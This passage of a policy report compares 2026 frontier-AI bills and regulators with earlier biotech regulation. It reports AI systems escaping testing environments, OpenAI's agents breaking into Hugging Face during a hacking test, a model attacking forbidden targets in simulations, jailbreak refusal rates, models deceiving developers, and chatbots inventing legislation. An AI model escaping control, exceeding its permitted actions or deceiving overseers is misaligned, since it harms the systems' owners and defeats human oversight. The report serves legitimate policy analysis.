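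The main bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), tries to deal with this by counting spending as well. It came from Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wants to revive OTA, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Any developer above 10^26 operations would have to report accidents. "Large" developers, which also took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would have to publish safety plans and hire auditors. "Very large" ones, with $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would face the strictest checks. Because a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, one with no revenue would escape most of the duties, however much it spent.

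The sponsors' text gives the compute threshold as ten multiplied by 26, or 260 operations, which would cover every model ever trained. This is evidently a typo for 10^26, and the committee can easily correct it.

### How a capable model stays below the line

In late 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula would give about 6 × 10^25 operations if every parameter were used for every token. But DeepSeek divided the model into parts and used only about 37 billion parameters for each token, which cut the total to about 3 × 10^24, less than a third of the European threshold. A month later the company released a further-trained version that did about as well as OpenAI's best public model on several reasoning tests.

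Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains much of the larger one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in the original training run and later modifications, but does not mention the computation the larger model used to produce the answers. Its drafters clearly knew about distillation, because an emergency order under the bill would normally also cover new models trained largely on the banned model's outputs.

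A third route is to let the model do more computation when it answers a question. It can try several approaches and check its work, which improves the answer, but a limit on training computation doesn't count the computation this takes. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already said that efficiency, distillation and newer training methods had undermined the European threshold.

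The threshold can also cover too many models. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an article for lawyers, notes that models trained on images and sound as well as text can need more calculation, which is one reason two models trained with the same total amount of calculation may differ widely in ability. LawAI, a legal research institute, told California's advisers that a threshold could cover models that no longer need attention while missing smaller ones that do.

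### Who may move the line

The EU left this problem to the Commission, its executive, which can change the threshold by a delegated act. This is a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. In Britain, both Houses of Parliament had to vote for the mitochondrial donation regulations. A delegated act can take effect without a vote, which makes the threshold easier to update but weakens scrutiny.

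The Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt this by sending a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may be dangerous enough to designate. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*. Other criteria include test results and the number of users. Of the provisions in these laws, this one best handles a model like DeepSeek's because officials can act on what a model does without first changing the general rule, but it works only if the Commission has enough staff to notice such models.

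California's legislators considered a similar delegation and rejected it. An early version of SB 1047, a stricter bill, would have let a new state body set the compute threshold from 2027, according to a California Assembly analysis. Legislators removed most of this flexibility before passing the bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. LawAI warned the next year that legislators would probably leave updating mechanisms out of the next law too unless somebody championed them. This largely happened with SB 53, whose drafters first gave the attorney general power to adjust the definitions and then removed it.

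SB 53 retains a yearly review. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the state's Department of Technology advises legislators on how to keep the law's scope up to date, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The legislature can ignore them, as the Australian government could ignore the Lockhart committee. But SB 53 is a short law with a numerical threshold, and a bill to change that threshold would be much easier to pass than a new bioethics act.

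New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Such rules can fill in details of an act but usually can't change its definitions.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would have to review the compute and money thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but the under secretary could only raise it. The sponsors presumably wanted to assure small companies that officials would never extend the law to them. But if a model trained with 10^25 operations proved dangerous, Commerce would have to ask Congress for a new law before it could act.

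The EU has also changed its timetable. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, as planned, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Most of those rules now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026.

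### Making companies supply the evidence

Legislators deciding about recombinant DNA could read published research, much of it by scientists with public grants. Most of what is known about the newest AI models is held by the companies that make them, so the American state laws are mainly meant to make those companies disclose it.

The first duty of a large developer in California is to publish a plan explaining how it tests for catastrophic risks, how it would respond to them and how it protects its models from theft. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York has the same requirement and definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Each company decides what its plan contains and what counts as too dangerous. Outsiders can compare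 the published plans, and officials can fine a company that breaks its own.

The second duty is to report accidents. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk, and New York allows 72 hours. A company will seldom understand an accident within three days, but New York requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. New York's shorter deadline suits a brief early warning, which is probably more useful to officials than a polished account two weeks later.

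The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. New York counts a loss of control over a model only if it kills or injures someone, though a separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The federal FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. When the sponsors introduced the bill, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that a leading AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). New York's law might not require a report of such an escape if nobody was hurt. The federal wording is better because regulators would learn most from the harmless escapes.

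Illinois added a third duty, an annual audit. From January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in revenue must pay an independent auditor to check that they comply, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's legislators had planned to require audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement.

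An audit of this kind can show that a company followed its plan, but not that the plan was any good. The FRONTIER Act would require the same audit of large developers. For the very largest, it would also require a private body licensed by the Commerce Department to judge, at least every six months, whether the company's precautions were adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes that the department would license these bodies and Congress would not write detailed technical standards into law.

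Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That depends partly on facts and partly on how much danger the public should accept, which legislators are supposed to decide. The HFEA makes similar judgements about embryos, but ministers appoint its members and it publishes its reasons. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private firm would judge the company that pays it. These firms would have to be independent of the AI industry, and expert panels would advise on which of them get a licence. GAO would report every year on whether there were enough firms and whether they were independent. But the bill would protect the firms from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would remove one reason to be careful.

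Legislators would see little of the evidence. The under secretary would send Congress a yearly report on accidents with the companies' names removed, so members could not learn from it which company had lost control of a model.

### Who can stop a model

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself or appoint outside experts to do it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice. Unlike the HFEA, which issues licences, the Commission intervenes after a model is on the market.

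In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden companies to release an AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, follows California's law and contains no such ban.

In the United States, the executive branch acted without a new law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to obtain approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this an unprecedented use of export control laws, which govern transfers of sensitive technology abroad. Anthropic responded by blocking both models for everyone, and the administration gave no public explanation, according to the Cato Institute. As with gain-of-function research,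 officials extended a power they already had, and Congress did not help decide what it covered.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this improvisation with a procedure. If the secretary of commerce decided provisionally that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary could order the company to stop developing or using it. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger were too close. It would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the department would have 30 days to hold it and decide. A provisional order would generally lapse after 45 days. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it, each time with fresh written findings. The company could ask a federal court in Washington to overturn the order only at that stage, except on constitutional grounds. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison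 for up to ten years.

Anthropic's proposals have changed over time. In June 2026 it proposed mandatory independent tests for models above 10^25 operations and government power to block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking anything. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger would have to be imminent, exceed the same 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

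The judge would decide "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company and its users. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the easiest audit at the lowest price.

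The main question is who should bear the risk of delay. If the government must win in court first, a dangerous model may stay in use while lawyers argue. If it may act first, an official with a grudge can shut down a company's main product for weeks, and June 2026 showed that this fear is realistic. When a danger is imminent, acting first seems right, and the HFEA can already suspend a licence for three months at a time. But the FRONTIER Act's safeguard is weak, because the secretary need only consult the under secretary and could issue a provisional order without any technical assessment. Requiring an expert panel to agree within a few days would protect companies better than review by a judge who knows nothing about AI, and would be faster.

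Both bills would also stop other officials from suspending models over catastrophic risk and would override state laws on safety plans, audits and accident reports. Anthropic has said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it will revise it. The same question of whether federal rules should displace stricter local ones did more than any scientific dispute to stall the recombinant DNA bills.

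### A ban on superintelligence

In September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed the only true statutory limit. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would ban the development of any system that could match or exceed human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or plan and carry out the overthrow of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had rules and a review process, according to Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

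The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits that could lead to superintelligence. One is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that the sponsors' own press release describes current models as able to automate research and hack into computers, which is another listed trait. On that reading, the bill would ban systems the companies already have. METR, a non-profit group that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. The bill's wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

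The ban on precursor traits would outlast the pause, which ends once the new department is ready. The sponsors might answer that they want to stop current development, which the pause would do anyway. But if today's models have those traits, companies would have to remove them before resuming. Under the bill, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, though it is not clear that anyone knows how to remove a model's research skills without affecting its other abilities.

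Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, and hopes some Republicans would support it. Reason points out that the present bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. A workable ban would need a definition that an inspector could apply, such as a limit on the share of research that a company may leave to AI without human review. That share would be far harder to measure than days or operations, because a company could claim that a human was in charge of almost any project.

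### Where the drafters got their expertise

The EU's law gives experts a formal role. Besides the scientific panel, independent specialists, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of a code of practice on how developers can meet their duties.

After vetoing SB 1047, California governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics to study frontier AI. They reported in June 2025, and within weeks Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, rewrote SB 53 to include their findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Much like the Warnock committee, the group gave legislators who disliked the first proposal something else to vote for.

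New York and Illinois then borrowed from California, which is a way for a legislature to get technical drafting with little effort. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 and the House followed eight days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. If the original contains a mistake, all three states may share it.

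Congress relied on both its members and outsiders for expertise. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, a rare qualification in Congress. He spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state laws, and Trahan said that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to act, according to LawAI. They published a discussion draft in June, and Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credits researchers and campaigners with improving it before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

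Anthropic's draft is also a kind of technical advice from a source with an obvious stake, like the bill a Harvard lobbyist wrote for the House in 1977. Hashim thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on companies' security, models that escape their test environments, and AI that does AI research. Developers know these subjects better than congressional aides do, and members could copy the provisions without adopting Anthropic's view of who should be able to stop it.

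## Whether these instruments can keep pace with frontier AI

Parliament took twelve years after the first IVF birth to pass a law on embryo research, but it banned the cloning of babies only 19 days after a court ruling. Legislators who want to control frontier AI would have to work closer to the second speed, because developers now release new models every few weeks.

### How long decisions have taken

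| What prompted the decision | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First IVF birth, July 1978 | British act on embryo research, November 1990 | 12 years |
| Scientists' letter on recombinant DNA, July 1974 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 23 months |
| First human embryonic stem cells, November 1998 | British regulations allowing such research, January 2001 | Just over 2 years |
| Court ruling on cloned embryos, 15 November 2001 | Act against cloning babies, 4 December 2001 | 19 days |
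| H5N1 ferret studies, 2011 | Pause in federal funding, October 2014 | 3 years |
| H5N1 ferret studies, 2011 | Ban on federal funding, July 2026 | 15 years |
| Inspection for the Crick's gene-editing licence, October 2015 | Licence, January 2016 | Under 3 months |
| Veto of California's SB 1047, September 2024 | SB 53 in force, January 2026 | 15 months |
| Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model, April 2026 | Export controls on Mythos, June 2026 | About 2 months |
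| A committee's request to OTA | A study, which bound nobody | 18 to 24 months |

The figures depend on the starting date. Parliament looks about twice as fast on embryos if one counts from the Warnock report in 1984 instead of Louise Brown's birth. But the pathogen decisions would look slow from any starting date.

In 2001, ministers needed Parliament to settle one simple question, whether placing a cloned embryo in a woman should be legal, and almost every member gave the same answer. The Crick's application was technically much harder, but the HFEA already had inspectors and reviewers, and Parliament had removed the legal obstacle in 2008. The Commerce Department also already had its export powers in June 2026. In the pathogen dispute, however, scientists disagreed about which experiments were dangerous, and no regulator had the power to license them.

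Most of the quick decisions therefore followed years of work settling the moral question, building the regulator or drafting the legal power. The cloning ban is the main exception, and it worked only because the question was so simple.

### AI's pace

ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of machine reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test consists of games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Ordinary people can solve all of them. At launch, every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78 per cent on 9 July, in ARC Prize's published results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent on 24 July, OpenAI's GPT-6 reached 99.95 per cent on 2 September, and its successor scored 100 per cent on 17 November.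 An OTA study started in March 2026 would have come out between September 2027 and March 2028.

Part of the leap in September came from a change in the test conditions. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6's largest version, Astra, with OpenAI's own tools for preserving its reasoning between moves. Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent with the tools, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Doubling the best score in six weeks is still very fast. But the gap between the setups shows the risk of basing a law on test scores, since a ban on models that score above 80 per cent would have covered Astra with the tools and missed it without them.

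Scores on a single test also exaggerate how smoothly and how fast AI improves. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, so scores can jump from almost zero to a perfect score. ARC Prize's games also have fixed rules and goals, unlike most situations in which a model could do harm.

Release dates matter more to a regulator. ARC Prize lists four successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models between 9 July and 17 November, about six weeks apart on average. The HFEA decided on the Crick's application quickly, but it still took nearly twice that long after the inspection.

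### Which conditions carry over

| | British embryo research | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Pathogen research in the US | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | A few licensed laboratories | Many universities, few companies | A small number of specialist laboratories | Three leading American companies, and a dozen or so behind them |
| Who pays | Mixed, but the law covers everyone | Mostly federal agencies | Federal agencies, with about a quarter private | Companies |
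| What outsiders can see | Records at both clinic and laboratory | Grant proposals and published papers | Scattered accident reports | Mostly what companies disclose |
| Agreement on where harm begins | None, but most accepted a line | Disputed, then mostly settled | None | None |
| Foreign competition | Minor | Mainly a race to publish | Some, with work also done abroad | Strong |

The condition most favourable to regulating AI is the small number of leading developers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders, so inspectors would have fewer organisations to get to know than the HFEA does with its clinics, and Congress would know whom to summon.

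Congress has the least control over privately funded research. AI companies have no grants to lose, and no law requires them to get a federal agency's approval, so neither NIH's grant conditions nor an appropriations rider would restrain them.

Legislators also lack an agreed limit for AI models. Nobody has found a measure of a model's danger that is as easy to accept and check as the 14-day limit on embryo research, and each company writes its own definitions.

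Competition limits how long one country can hold its companies back. On ARC-AGI-3, DeepSeek's model of 17 October scored 5.81 per cent, slightly below GPT-5.6's score three months earlier. By that October, the leading American models had passed 95 per cent. A pause of a few weeks would probably not give a Chinese company the lead, though one of several years might. Companies that copy the leaders' outputs would also slow somewhat if the leaders stopped.

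### One training run, instrument by instrument

Developers may have to decide whether to start a training run that their own tests suggest could produce a dangerous ability. OpenAI faced almost exactly this decision in August 2026. It had already paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. On 7 August it announced that Astra, an unreleased model that had not been involved in the break-in, might have a "critical" ability to attack computers. Under the company's rules, described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal.

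OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also held back some large reinforcement learning runs meant to produce future versions of Astra. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. On 28 August, with new requirements in place, OpenAI restarted the largest run. Four days later, its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the present version was critical and said the company would release it soon.

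OpenAI knew the most at every stage. It wrote the definition, ran the tests with help from outside experts, set the conditions for resuming and judged when it had met them. The public learned on 7 August that the model might be dangerous. No law required OpenAI to ask anyone before restarting the run. White House officials may have had a say through the testing framework they finalised that month, but have not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

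The company took real precautions. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 59 per cent. In a simulated hacking test where researchers had planted forbidden targets, Sol went after them in 56 per cent of runs and Astra never did. But a company that wants to sell the model decided whether 91.5 per cent was enough, a question that depends on how much danger the public should accept.

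#### A limit in law

Under a statutory limit on computation, everyone would have known in advance whether the run was legal. But OpenAI worried about Astra because of what it did in tests, which the amount of computation alone would not have revealed. Under a limit on what a model can do, like the ban on hacking skills in the Sanders and Casar bill, a developer might discover only after training that it had broken the law, and the threat of prison would give it a reason not to test for the banned ability.

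#### A licence

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. It would not have stopped the run, which came long before any release. A regulator modeled on the HFEA would have seen the August test results in an application, but at the HFEA's speed it would have answered in early November, shortly before OpenAI released another version. A better design would license a company's laboratories and security for a year or so, as the HFEA licenses whole projects, and review a single run only when test results crossed a set threshold.

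#### A pause, or public money

Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce its pause, and the same was true of the one Paul Berg and his colleagues proposed in 1974. Berg's group left the decision about when to resume to an international meeting and NIH, while OpenAI decided alone. OpenAI deserves credit for stopping, since the delay held back its own product. Withholding public money would have done little, because the company did not need a grant to train the model.

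#### Rules and emergency orders

Only the draft SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would clearly have reached the run. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how, under the bill, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used, even internally. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow. Officials would then have known about the August results at roughly the same time as OpenAI's managers, and could have refused to let the run resume. But most of these provisions would start 18 months after the bill became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would apply from July 2028.

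The commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately, but the secretary would still have had to decide whether a model that OpenAI was keeping under tight control was dangerous enough to halt. An order would also work only if the company could obey it. *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from Rep. Lieu's office, quotes a supporter of the proposed AI Kill Switch Act who points out that no law guarantees a company can halt a system that has slipped out of human control.

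#### Advice

A revived technology office with a two-week deadline could have answered a senator's 7 August question by 21 August, a week before the run resumed. The senator would have learned what the tests measured and which experts disagreed with OpenAI. But Congress was in its August recess, and the office would have had the power only to advise, not to stop the training run.

### Chatbots in congressional offices

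Members may be able to learn faster by using AI themselves. The House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, and staff now use about half of them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). The Senate approved Copilot, Google's Gemini and ChatGPT for staff work in a memo reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*. One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills, and his subcommittee has used AI to suggest hearing witnesses and questions for them.

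*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, recommends using the models to search and compare more text than a team could read, and to write first drafts. These tasks took up much of the time in an OTA study. Models cannot replace the balanced panels that made members of Congress trust OTA's reports.

House rules forbid staff from using AI to finalise legislation or giving it constituents' personal details. Most staff interviewed by reporters did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them. Staff also say the tools occasionally invent bills that do not exist. In summer 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply, including its time stamp, into the public summary of an amendment to the defence bill.

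Researchers have found similar errors in controlled tests. In *PolicyLLM* (2026), which examined models' mistakes on public policy questions, one model picked New Mexico instead of California as a state that had adopted a particular health policy. *Sci2Pol* (2025) tested how well models turn scientific papers into policy briefs, and it lists invented claims as one of four main kinds of failure. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official explanations attached to Romanian bills. The models did well on clearly structured subjects that were well covered in their training data, and tended to make things up elsewhere. Checkers without specialist knowledge were more likely to miss an invented fact, and legislators without time to verify it were more likely to believe it.

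The models available in late 2026 are stronger than the ones in these tests and probably make fewer such mistakes. But rarer mistakes are harder to catch because staff stop looking for them. The Romanian result is also especially worrying for new science, where models have had little to learn from and few aides can check their answers.

There is also a conflict of interest when an aide asks Claude to summarise Anthropic's draft bill, because Anthropic makes Claude and wants the bill. This need not distort the summary, but Congress appears to have no routine way of checking. Offices could cheaply ask two companies' models the same question and send any disagreement to GAO.

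### The arguments over what to do next

Congress could leave AI decisions to the president, whose administration made the fastest ones in 2026. Two weeks after the June export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had cleared a wider launch. The Center for American Progress, which opposes Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Officials also have intelligence that members of Congress lack. But outsiders cannot see how officials decide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that the public does not know which models the unpublished framework covers. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" and leaves out the Democrats.

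The White House has been more open about a separate voluntary agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to adopt minimum internal standards a month later. The companies set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that breaks its promises faces no penalty comparable to losing NIH grants.

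*A licensing regulator.* Trump stated in his order of 2 June that it authorised no mandatory licensing, yet companies now wait for government approval before releasing their strongest models. If licensing is happening anyway, Congress could at least require published standards and a right of appeal. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's present practice into law. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff admits he is "far from an expert" on AI, but legislators do not need to be experts to create a licensing body, as Kenneth Clarke showed in 1990. The bill's weakness is that it applies at release, so it would not have covered the test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

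Legislators are starting with disclosure because they cannot set sound limits until they know where the danger begins, and companies have most of the evidence. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act therefore contains no binding federal safety standards, although the government could still block a dangerous model. Another House bill would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their successors. Rep. Whitesides's office presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for tools to slow automated AI development. Disclosure is also easier to agree on. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors took only seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into a bill, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. But when OpenAI disclosed a danger in August, within a day of recognising it, Congress had given nobody a clear power to act on the news, so disclosure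 needs to come with a power to stop a run.

*Congress's own experts.* Moran (2026) reports in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. Members without independent advice will hear mostly from these companies. OTA was most useful when members had several plans to compare, as with the human genome, and they now have three serious AI bills. GAO's science team would have to compare them, because a new office would not be ready in time. The stronger argument for a new office is that members will have to revise whatever they pass, when it could advise them.

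One argument for legislating little is that early laws can lock in early mistakes, and the embryo rider has hardly changed in thirty years. Congress passed none of its recombinant DNA bills, and no disaster followed. A strict American law could also help foreign rivals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a federal government worried that regulation would chill AI development. Trump still opposed regulation in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

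Three months later the politics look different. All three new bills would leave stronger state laws in place, removing one old source of deadlock. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, although Jay Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. The comparison with the 1970s is also weaker than it looks, because NIH's conditions restrained most biologists while Congress argued, whereas AI companies face little more than promises and state disclosure laws. One company's agents have already broken into another's computers.
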